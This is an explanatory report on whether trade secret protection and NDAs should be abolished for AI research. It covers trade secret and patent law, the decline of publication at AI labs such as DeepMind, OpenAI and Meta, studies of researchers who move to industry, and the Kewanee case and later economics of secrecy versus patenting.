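# Should trade secret protection and NDAs be abolished for AI research, and would more research be published?

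## What do trade secret law and NDAs protect in AI research, and what would abolishing them mean?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not generally know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Examples include the formula for Coca-Cola and Google's search algorithm. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* puts the value of American businesses' trade secrets at roughly $5 trillion, more than the value of their patents. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sell access to their models but keep many of their best training methods secret, with the help of two legal instruments. Trade secret law lets a company sue people who steal or leak its secrets. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone promises not to reveal or use specified information.

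Some people want to abolish trade secret protection and NDAs, at least for AI research. They argue that patents already reward inventors in exchange for publishing, and that a law rewarding them for secrecy defeats that purpose. Opponents reply that secrecy helps fund very expensive research, that companies would only hide their work better without these protections, or that wider publication would be dangerous. Before weighing these arguments, it helps to know what a legislature would be abolishing, since current law covers more than people tend to assume in some ways and less in others.

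### What the law protects

American trade secret law rests mainly on two statutes. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law from 1979. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which Congress passed in 2016 and based on the uniform act, also lets companies sue in federal court. Sprankling describes the two as almost identical in substance.

The federal definition of a trade secret, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers nearly any business, scientific or technical information, including methods, formulas and computer code, written down or not. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. It must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. No office examines or registers trade secrets, and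 protection lasts as long as the information stays secret and keeps that value.

Misappropriation means getting, using or disclosing a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone else to break a duty of secrecy. A company that stole nothing can still be liable if it uses a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, came through a thief or someone with a duty to keep it secret. A court can order the offender to stop and can award damages for the owner's loss and the offender's gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that sum. The U.S. Code chapter *Protection of Trade Secrets* also makes economic espionage and theft of trade secrets separate criminal offences.

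Trade secret law allows anyone to work out the same thing independently, or to buy a product and take it apart to see how it works (reverse engineering). Employees may also take their general skill and experience to the next job, although judges have never found a clear way to separate an engineer's experience from the employer's secrets. An injunction under the federal Act cannot stop people from taking a job. A judge may attach conditions to the new job, but only on evidence that the employee threatens to misappropriate a secret, not merely because of what the employee knows.

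These limits have already mattered in AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that it had poached staff and encouraged them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she permanently dismissed a narrower complaint, holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew the recruit might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s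 xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The law therefore does not stop researchers from taking knowledge to a new laboratory, but it does make the move legally risky. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe such suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees.

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted in 2016, uses much the same tests and also leaves independent discovery and reverse engineering lawful. Kilic (2024) explains in *Into Uncharted Waters* that American lawyers have come to treat trade secrets as a form of intellectual property, whereas European law does not recognise an exclusive right in them and treats misappropriation as a kind of unfair competition. The directive also has exceptions for whistleblowing and protecting other legitimate interests.

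Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires disclosure. The inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled reader to make and use it, and must convince an examiner that it is new, not obvious, and of a kind that patents can cover. The patent office usually publishes the application after eighteen months, even if it has not yet granted the patent. In return for disclosure, a granted patent lets the inventor stop everyone else from making, using or selling the invention until twenty years after filing, including rivals who came up with it independently. Lawyers call this exchange the patent bargain. A trade secret requires no disclosure and can last forever, but it gives its owner no protection against a rival who independently has the same idea.

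### Six things an AI company might hold

The statutory tests are abstract, and they give rather different results for different parts of an AI company's work.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are perhaps the clearest case of what trade secret law can protect in AI. Customers send questions to the company's servers and get answers back without ever receiving the file of weights. Hrdy (2025), in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy*, thinks weights can potentially qualify, and observes that OpenAI has released the weights of its open model but not those of its other ChatGPT models. Publishing the weights would end the protection at once. The law is less clear on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the first to copy its abilities. Distillation looks like reverse engineering, which is lawful, but it usually breaks the seller's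 terms of use, and the courts have not yet settled which matters more.

Training code also easily qualifies as a trade secret. Congress included "programs, or codes" in the definition, and a company that limits access to its code repository has probably taken reasonable measures to keep the code secret. Copyright protects the text of the code too, so someone who took the files would face liability even without trade secret law.

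Suppose a researcher has a new architecture idea, a way of connecting the layers of a neural network that makes training more stable. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, counts architecture and even research ideas among the things that can be secrets, and the statute covers ideas that exist only in people's heads. But such an idea may fit into a sentence. The researcher cannot leave it behind when changing jobs, and after a few years may no longer be able to tell whether it was the employer's secret or part of knowing how to train networks. A rival may also find it independently, and then the first company has no claim.

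A data mixture is the recipe for a model's training data: how much computer code and web text to include, which filters to apply, and what order to use. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI has challenged the requirement in court, arguing that it would destroy the company's trade secrets. Hattingh (2026) doubts this in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. A company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the specific rule, which is what a competitor could copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries.

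A list of failed experiments can also be a trade secret. Lawyers call this "negative know-how", and the Congressional Research Service, in *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy*, includes it among the information that may give a firm an edge. Because a single large training run is so expensive, the list would be valuable to a rival, which could skip the same dead ends. But misappropriation would be hard to prove, because the company would have to show that a competitor had used the list to decide which experiments not to run.

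Finally, Hattingh thinks the mere fact that a company has reached some capability can qualify as a trade secret if the company treats it as one and would lose its edge by revealing it. That seems right, since rivals who learn that something is possible know where to put their own effort. But the secret lasts only until the product goes on sale, or until rumours reveal it sooner.

Weights and code are large files, which a company can guard with access controls and security staff even without legal protection. A short idea that twenty people carry in their heads is much harder to guard that way, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters most for ideas like this, which are also what a research paper would contain. They are usually called algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods that make AI training or use cheaper or better, and most of the argument over openness in AI research is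 about them.

### What an NDA adds

Nearly everyone who works at an AI company signs an NDA. These agreements help the company show that it took reasonable measures to keep its information secret, as trade secret law requires. They also put the duty of confidence in writing, so an employee who passes a secret on can hardly deny having had that duty.

An NDA also gives the company a separate claim for breach of contract. The company must prove only that the employee promised to keep the information confidential and did not, without showing that it had independent economic value or met the rest of the statutory definition of a trade secret. An NDA can therefore cover more than trade secret law does, including old results or internal plans that no competitor would pay for, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce very broad ones. This breadth worries people who want AI employees to be able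 to warn the public. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, companies can use broad NDAs to neutralise a whistleblower statute unless the statute makes such agreements unenforceable. However, an NDA is weaker than trade secret law in one respect, because it binds only the people who signed it and so does not bind a rival company.

Non-compete and non-disparagement agreements are often discussed alongside NDAs. A non-compete bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a time, whatever the employee knows, whereas an NDA restricts only the sharing of information. California, where much of the American AI industry is based, does not enforce non-competes against employees. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, and it can forbid remarks that contain no secret. OpenAI had such agreements with former staff. *Non-Disparagement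 Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that tracked which former staff the company had released from these agreements, found people on its list who had gone on to work in safety evaluation and AI policy, and questioned how well they could judge a company they had promised not to criticise. This is a serious concern, but a law that voided every non-disparagement agreement would leave companies' methods as secret as before.

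### Three policies that go by the name of abolition

People who want to "abolish" trade secrets in AI may mean any of three policies, which would have quite different effects. To compare them, suppose a company discovers that changing the order of a model's training data cuts the cost of a training run by a tenth. The trick takes two sentences to explain. Twenty employees know it, all have signed NDAs, and one of them, an engineer, is about to join a rival.

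Under current law, the engineer may take the job but may not use or disclose the trick there. If she explains it to her new colleagues, her old employer can sue her for misappropriation and breach of contract, and can sue the rival if it knew or should have known where the trick came from. If she posts it online, she is just as liable, but the trick is no longer secret and everyone else can generally use it. If the rival's own researchers discover the trick independently, nobody has done anything wrong.

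**Repeal** means ending legal claims for trade secret misappropriation. Companies could still keep secrets, but without trade secret law to protect them. The company could still sue the engineer for breaking her NDA. The rival could use whatever she told it, although the company might still sue it for inducing her to break her contract, so a thorough repeal would have to address that claim too. Congress could not achieve this by repealing only the federal Act, which leaves state law in force. A complete repeal would also have to cover state statutes, the judge-made law on which New York still relies, and the criminal offences. Even then, breaking into a building or a computer to get the trick would remain illegal under other laws.

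**NDA non-enforcement** is a rule that courts will not uphold contracts forbidding people to share AI research. By itself, it would end the contract claim against the engineer but not the misappropriation claim, which does not depend on a written contract. The statute covers anyone who learned a secret in circumstances that created a duty to keep it, and judges often find such a duty in the employment relationship. The engineer would still be liable for passing on the trick, and so would her new employer. The rule would mainly free her to talk about research that does not qualify as a trade secret. It might also require the company to rely more on controlling access to information, because it could no longer cite its NDAs as a reasonable measure to protect its secrets.

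All twenty employees could tell the trick to whomever they liked without fear of a lawsuit only if a legislature both repealed trade secret law and stopped enforcement of NDAs. This is probably what most people mean by abolition. Even then, nobody would have to publish anything. The company could tell five people instead of twenty next time and, where employment law allows, dismiss an engineer who talked.

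**A duty to publish** would require companies to disclose their research, which goes further than the other two policies. The company itself would have to write up the trick, even if all twenty employees would rather keep it quiet. The rival could then read about it and use it, unless the company had patented it first, and it would hardly matter where the engineer worked. But unlike repeal, a duty to publish requires somebody to decide what counts as research and how soon it must be published, and to check that the company is not holding anything back. Such a rule could also leave trade secret law in place for whatever it exempts, such as model weights. In the United States, it also invites a constitutional challenge like the one xAI has brought in California.

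### Who has proposed what

People argue for full abolition in AI mainly in informal discussions, such as web forums where programmers complain that commercial research is far ahead of the published literature. No prominent advocate seems to have worked the idea out as a policy. The general idea is older than the AI industry, and by 1989 philosophers of property were debating whether to eliminate most trade secrets and rely more on patents.

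Legal scholars have proposed narrower changes. Hrdy and Lemley (2021), in *Abandoning Trade Secrets*, argue that once a company has abandoned a secret, the employees who know it should be free to disclose or use it. Kilic wants public-interest exceptions in trade secret law, like those that other intellectual property rights already have. The state bills that would make AI developers publish their safety protocols let developers redact trade secrets, and Hattingh (2025) would remove that option where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk. Keller and Aplin, however, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, expect such exceptions to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. On NDAs, LawAI comes closest to a detailed proposal, but it concerns whistleblowers rather than researchers who want to share a method.

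The proposals that come closest to opening up AI research as a whole would require companies to publish. Kapczynski argues that legislatures can make the disclosure of corporate secrets a condition of taking part in a market, whenever the information sheds light on a product or service. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, goes much further. It proposes "total research transparency", under which the public could see nearly all frontier AI research at once while the weights stayed secure. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, group member Daniel Kokotajlo contrasted this with AI projects "hoarding their secrets" for competitive reasons. The plan is part of a proposed treaty between the United States and China, so it assumes a degree of state control over AI that neither repealing trade secret law nor refusing to enforce NDAs would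 require. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the evaluation group METR, welcomes the idea but concedes that it would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to all but wipe out their own intellectual property. The researcher thinks the world will probably have to settle for something more limited, with outside auditors.

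## How much do AI companies publish now, and why did they ever publish?

AI companies used to share the methods behind their most capable models and have largely stopped, and the case for abolition starts from this change. AI research in general, however, has produced more papers every year. Companies also published most freely when they could already have used trade secret law and NDAs, which raises the question of why they published at all.

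### From the Transformer to GPT-4

In 2017 researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced a neural network architecture called the Transformer. Anyone with the right skills could build one from the paper, and many people did. Nearly all of today's large language models, including OpenAI's GPT models (the T stands for Transformer), use it or a close variant. Google was late to make money from its own idea, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

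Publishing a result like this was normal then. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) describes how the big technology companies spent about a decade luring academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Universities lost these researchers but could still read their discoveries, made with computing power that no university could afford. OpenAI also let its researchers publish. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and listed the training datasets, with each one's share of the mixture.

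OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, by contrast gave test scores and safety evaluations at length but left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. An outsider cannot easily tell how much each mattered, because both are reasons to withhold the same details.

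OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two papers, and it showed how much money a language model could make. Albergotti reports that the leading companies then began asking employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Google disclosed little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said it would keep publishing all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the exception at the time, with public research and partly open models.

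The law did not change in any comparable way. The Defend Trade Secrets Act was already a year old when Google published the Transformer paper, and the state laws were much older. Companies therefore published some of their best work while they had every legal means of keeping it secret, and stopped when publishing began to hurt their business. This suggests that the turn to secrecy had mainly commercial causes, but it does not settle whether removing legal protection now would reverse it.

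### Stricter rules since 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts the article, for which the newspaper spoke to seven current and former research scientists there. They described a tougher vetting process, in which researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images). One current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today.

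Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Gemini look worse than other models. Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News. A competitor would learn no method from most of these unflattering comparisons. Some of what a company withholds is just embarrassing or awkward, and its value as a secret has little to do with what the research cost.

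DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). An embargo is milder than what OpenAI did with GPT-4, since the paper is eventually published. But leading companies now release new models every few months, so a six-month delay may cover much of the time in which a method gives its owner an advantage.

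DeepMind's embargo applied to strategic work on generative AI, where Google competes with OpenAI, so some critics probably overstate how far the rules reach. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins, as readily under the new rules (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The tougher vetting may still affect other fields.

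Meta became less of an exception later in 2025, when its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had to put its work through an additional review before publishing it, according to two people who spoke to Huang and Weinberg for *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Some employees felt that this limited their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, the lab's best-known researcher, considered stepping down in September, though partly because Meta had appointed someone else as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. A Meta spokesperson said in a statement in heise online's *FAIR* that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. Both accounts could be accurate, since an extra review can discourage researchers from writing papers even if the company doesn't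 forbid any.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they fear the findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). If a company gets this control through a contract with the evaluator, not enforcing NDAs could affect safety testing even if it didn't lead the company to publish more of its own papers.

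### More papers, but fewer of the important details

None of this has reduced the total amount of AI research that people can read. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) reports retrieving 12,520 papers for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025 from the AI category of arXiv, the site where most computer scientists post their work before formal publication. Universities supplied the largest number throughout this period. Some of the growth may come from researchers using AI to write papers faster.

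Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Albergotti that big technology companies publish plenty of papers, but that these have become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. The institute's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) also reports that the industry withholds key information. Counting papers therefore misses most of what people are complaining about, since a company could publish five hundred papers a year and keep back the ten that would help a competitor.

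The same problem affects a 2026 preprint on bioRxiv about 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at $1 billion or more. More than half of them had no paper that met the study's criteria. This does not show that they are withholding discoveries, because many AI start-ups build applications on other companies' models and may do little research worth publishing. OpenAI has published many papers, so it would look fairly open in a count of this kind, however little it discloses about its newest models.

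### What happens when researchers join companies

A better method is to follow the same people over time. Two studies from 2026 do this, and both find that researchers publish far less after they move to a company.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publication records to confidential US Census Bureau employment data to track the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

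Because people who take company jobs might have been losing interest in publishing anyway, Akcigit and colleagues compared them with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. In the three years before the move, the two groups' output had followed similar trends. Three years after it, those who had gone to industry were writing 65% fewer papers a year and receiving 530% more patents, relative to those who had stayed in academia. Their earnings had also risen by 63% more.

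Academics patent so little to begin with that the patent figure sounds more dramatic than it is. The chance that a researcher would patent anything in a given year rose by 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing a paper fell by 30 points, or about a third. Patents are also a form of publication, though whether other researchers learn much from them is a separate question.

We cannot tell from the data how much of the fall in papers is due to secrecy. A company may forbid a researcher to publish, or it may give her a product to build and no reward for writing papers. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, and people enter the data only once they have written a paper, so someone who went straight from a degree to a secretive laboratory never appears. Most importantly, the job moves took place between 2004 and 2018 and the data end in 2021, so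 the 65% drop comes from the period that people now remember as open. Even then, the average researcher who joined a company mostly stopped publishing, and the famous papers from Google and Facebook came from a rather unusual group of employees.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimated how many papers the public loses in this way. They matched computer science papers to the online career profiles of about 150,000 researchers, and compared people who moved to one of six big technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) with people who took tenure-track jobs at universities. Five years after the move, the company group published about 57% fewer papers a year relative to the university group. The gap was smaller for AI papers (46%) than for papers in other areas of computer science (65%). From these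 gaps, they estimated that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers go unpublished each year.

Miserocchi and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and explain that it could be too high or too low. The people who went to the six companies had been publishing more each year before they moved, especially on AI. The estimate is too high if they were only making a special effort to get hired, since their output would have dropped anyway, and too low if they were on their way to even more productive careers. The six companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Again, the data cannot be used to distinguish a paper that a company suppressed from one that nobody had time to write.

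A thousand papers a year is also few for a field that posts tens of thousands, although a simple count gives the Transformer paper the same weight as a minor improvement to an image classifier. The evidence on quality is mixed. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined the big companies became less likely to produce any cited work, but relatively more likely to produce an AI paper in the top tenth by citations. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of another publication database, found instead that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. The two studies use different comparisons, so both may be right, but they don't show that the missing papers are mostly the good ones. The most valuable discoveries of the past few years may be absent from both datasets because nobody published them.

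### Why companies gave research away

A company that publishes a method lets its competitors use it for free. A profit-seeking company might still publish for several reasons, most of which have become weaker.

The most common explanation for why AI companies published is that it helped them hire. In the early 2010s most people who understood neural networks worked at universities, where careers depend on papers. A professor who joined a company and stopped publishing would have found it hard to go back, and other employers would not have known what she had achieved there. The promise that she could keep publishing removed much of this risk.

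Miserocchi and colleagues also measured how getting a paper accepted affects a researcher's career. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, makes both accepted and rejected papers public, along with the referees' scores. The study covered about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one of the six big companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. For students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year. These effects are large, given that few authors ever make such a move.

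This shows clearly why a young researcher wants to publish, but less clearly why her employer should let her. A company can publish nothing itself and still recruit people based on papers they wrote elsewhere. Publishing may even harm the company by showing competitors whom to poach. Among authors who already worked for companies outside the big six, an accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one of the six by about 4 percentage points. So hiring gives a company a reason to publish mainly when good candidates insist on being allowed to publish and another employer would let them.

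The freedom to publish can also replace part of a salary. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists had received and found that employers who let their scientists publish tended to offer less money. The same may well have been true in AI, but the saving now looks small next to the value of the secrets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher would accept $1.6 million instead of $2 million if she could publish. Her employer would save $400,000. But if she published a trick that cut the cost of a $100 million training run by a tenth, every competitor who read the paper could save $10 million.

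Papers also build a company's reputation with investors, customers and job candidates. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, ahead of Microsoft, Stanford and Berkeley, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha cited by Sifted. Companies have since found that they can impress the same people while giving away less, by publishing a model's test scores. The GPT-4 report did this at length, showing competitors how good the model was but not how to build it.

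Another reason to publish is that outsiders may improve what a company releases. Meta and Google released PyTorch and TensorFlow, their software for building neural networks, and thousands of programmers found errors, added features and learned to use the tools before applying for jobs there. Google also benefited from years of outside work on the Transformer after publishing it, but so did OpenAI, which used the architecture to build ChatGPT and threatened Google's search business. The argument is strongest for widely used tools that companies don't sell. It gives a company little reason to reveal the data mixture or training method that makes its best model better than its competitors' models.

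Publishing also stops others from patenting the same idea, since a patent must cover something new. A company that does not want a patent may publish a method so that no competitor can patent it and demand payment. This can justify publishing a short technical description of something the company expects others to discover soon. It is a poor reason to reveal a method that competitors are unlikely to find, unless the company thinks they might patent it first.

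ChatGPT gave AI companies much more to lose by giving their methods away and did little to increase any of these benefits. That is enough to explain why the companies became less open, even if nobody became greedier or less idealistic. A reform would therefore have to do more than remind companies of the advantages of openness, which they already knew about when they made that change.

### Did researchers leave DeepMind because of its publication rules?

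If hiring is still an important reason to publish, a laboratory that restricts publication should find it harder to attract and keep researchers. DeepMind is the obvious test case because its publication rules changed at a roughly known time and it had been very attractive to academics before then.

Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the market for technical staff, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve such people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but three years later for only 18.6%. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think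 the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

Some of what former employees say supports this. One engineer told Nolan that most people who joined before ChatGPT had come to work in a research laboratory, and that Google then suddenly asked them to build products. But that complaint is about the work itself, and lifting the restrictions on papers would not have resolved it if everyone still had to work on Gemini.

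It is impossible to say how much the publication rules contributed to the departures, because too much else changed at the same time. Competitors were offering very high salaries, and OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer shares that might make employees very rich once the companies went public. DeepMind had fallen behind both of them, and Google had repeatedly delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three current employees and one former employee, who blamed the departures on poaching, rivals' share offers, frustration at being behind and exhaustion from 60-hour weeks. Publication rules do not come up in their accounts. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

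Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Anthropic withholds its findings on capabilities, OpenAI releases very little about its most advanced work, and Meta had added a review of its own. Someone who cared most about publishing would probably not have chosen these employers. Among the companies for which Nolan gives figures, Anthropic also had the most arrivals per departure in 2025, with 22, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Young, fast-growing companies always look good on this measure because they have few employees who could leave. Even so, there is little sign in these numbers that secrecy makes it much harder to hire or keep staff.

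The remaining 40% went elsewhere, and the publication rules may have mattered more to them. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly thirteen years to found his own company, and Hurd says unusually many of the more research-minded staff are doing the same, though start-ups can be just as secretive. In the 2010s a researcher who disliked one company's rules could move to another that let people publish freely, and companies had to take this into account. Now the leading laboratories all hold back their most valuable methods. A researcher who wants to work on the most capable models and also publish how they work has almost nowhere to go, so no laboratory has to worry about losing many people if it refuses to let them publish.

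## Does legal protection for secrets draw inventions away from patents?

Competition for researchers no longer gives AI companies much reason to publish. People who want to abolish trade secret protection hope that patents could give companies another reason, since getting a patent requires publishing the invention.

Some argue that trade secret law encourages inventors to keep their inventions secret instead of patenting them. A company with a patentable invention chooses whichever option it expects to earn more from. Trade secret law makes secrecy more profitable, because people are less likely to leak or steal a secret if its owner can sue them. Some companies that would have taken a patent without trade secret law therefore choose secrecy, and the public never sees the description that a patent would have required.

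In 1950 the economists Fritz Machlup and Edith Penrose complained that society gives something for nothing if "concealable inventions remain concealed and only unconcealable inventions are patented". *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) starts from this complaint. Anyone who buys a new kind of corkscrew can see how it works, so a patent on it teaches the public little, while a new way of hardening steel can stay hidden inside a factory for decades. If inventors patent the corkscrew and hide the steel process, the public grants exclusive rights mostly in return for descriptions it did not need. An AI training method is more like the steel process, since customers deal only with the finished model.

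The logic is sound, but the conclusion applies only to "some companies", and the case for abolition depends on how many. If secrecy is much better or much worse for a company than a patent, a change in trade secret law will not alter its choice.

### The Supreme Court's answer

The US Supreme Court considered this argument in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee Oil, began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. At first it could only grow crystals less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. Harshaw did not patent its methods but made employees sign agreements not to disclose them. Several later formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which grew a 17-inch crystal within eight months of opening.

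A trial court in Ohio ordered the former employees not to use or disclose 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed, as long as they stayed secret. An appeals court overturned the order because, it reasoned, Ohio could not protect methods that Harshaw could have patented but had used commercially until it was too late to apply. The Supreme Court sided with Harshaw by six votes to two.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the main opinion, considered how abolishing trade secret protection would affect different kinds of secrets. Many do not qualify for a patent, and he expected almost no extra disclosure of these because their owners could not get patents instead. Even if the owners applied, the patent office kept failed applications confidential. It generally no longer does, but an inventor who expects a refusal still has little reason to apply.

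Burger accepted that abolition would push some owners to seek patents on inventions that might or might not qualify. He expected many of these applications to fail. Others would produce patents the office should not have granted, and competitors might pay royalties on them rather than go to court. Owners would also stop licensing secrets to manufacturers they could not bind to silence, so Burger thought abolition could lead companies to hoard knowledge they now share in confidence.

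The remaining category was inventions that clearly qualify for a patent, where Burger agreed that the public has most to gain from disclosure. He wrote that the Court would have to strike down trade secret law if it created a substantial risk that the owners of these inventions would choose secrecy. But he called that possibility "remote indeed", because trade secret law gives weaker protection. A patent holder can stop anyone else from using the invention, whereas competitors may legally discover a trade secret independently or by taking the product apart, or may steal it in a way that the owner cannot prove. Even if an occasional inventor did choose secrecy, he reasoned, someone else would probably make the same discovery soon, because important discoveries usually occur to more than one person.

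Burger also rejected a compromise under which courts would protect every secret except those the owner should have patented. Judges would then have to decide, without a patent examiner's review, whether an invention deserved a patent. Oddly, the owner would also have to argue that the invention was too minor to patent, while the alleged thief argued that it deserved one.

Two other opinions took the danger more seriously. Justice Thurgood Marshall had "no doubt" that trade secret law sometimes discourages inventors from seeking patents. A company that plans to use an invention itself, rather than license it, may well prefer protection without a time limit to a patent, which then lasted 17 years. He suspected that Harshaw was an example. He still voted with the majority for Harshaw because Congress had known about trade secret law for generations and had never objected to it. He concluded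 that Congress meant to offer patents without forcing inventors to seek them.

Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice William Brennan. He argued that Congress had created patents because it believed there would be more innovation if inventors disclosed their work than if everyone worked in secret. Harshaw's process was such a great discovery that the company could almost certainly have patented it, getting 17 years of exclusive use in return for full disclosure. The court order instead protected the process with no time limit and required no disclosure. Douglas would have let Harshaw claim damages from the employees who broke their promises, but he would not have let a court forbid them to use the process. If Congress adopted this position today, which is milder than repeal, a company that used a competitor's method might have to pay for it but would not have to stop using it.

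The majority's view has prevailed in law, and Congress has since passed a trade secret statute of its own. But Burger's "remote indeed" was a poor prediction of how companies behave. He gave no figures to support it, and the case before him was evidence against it. Ganglmair and Reimers cite a 1986 survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield which suggests that companies kept between a sixth and a third of their patentable inventions secret. The survey does not measure how many of these they would have patented if trade secret law had been weaker.

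### When inventors prefer secrecy

*Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (Friedman, Landes and Posner, 1991) says of Burger's prediction, "This reasoning is incorrect," and describes three situations in which a sensible inventor keeps an invention secret even though a patent gives stronger protection. Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2013) open their work on the choice between patents and secrecy with both the prediction and this reply.

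An inventor may keep a patentable invention secret because it isn't worth much. Applying for a patent is expensive however little the invention earns, and the inventor must pay in advance. The cost of guarding a secret depends on how badly others want it, so a minor secret is cheap to keep.

An inventor may also choose secrecy because the invention is so hard to find that they expect competitors to need much longer than the term of a patent. Secrecy would then be profitable for longer than a patent. Friedman and colleagues have some sympathy for this inventor, who is in effect betting that the invention deserves a bigger reward than patent law allows, and loses the bet if somebody else finds it sooner.

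Finally, the invention may not qualify for a patent but may still take others a few years to work out. Suppose everyone agrees that competitors will discover it in five years. A patent lasting many times as long would reward the inventor far too much, and the law does not offer a five-year patent. Secrecy gives the inventor roughly the five years of protection the inventor deserves.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that trade secret law fills gaps in patent law. They accept that the public loses useful disclosures as a result but doubt that the loss is large.

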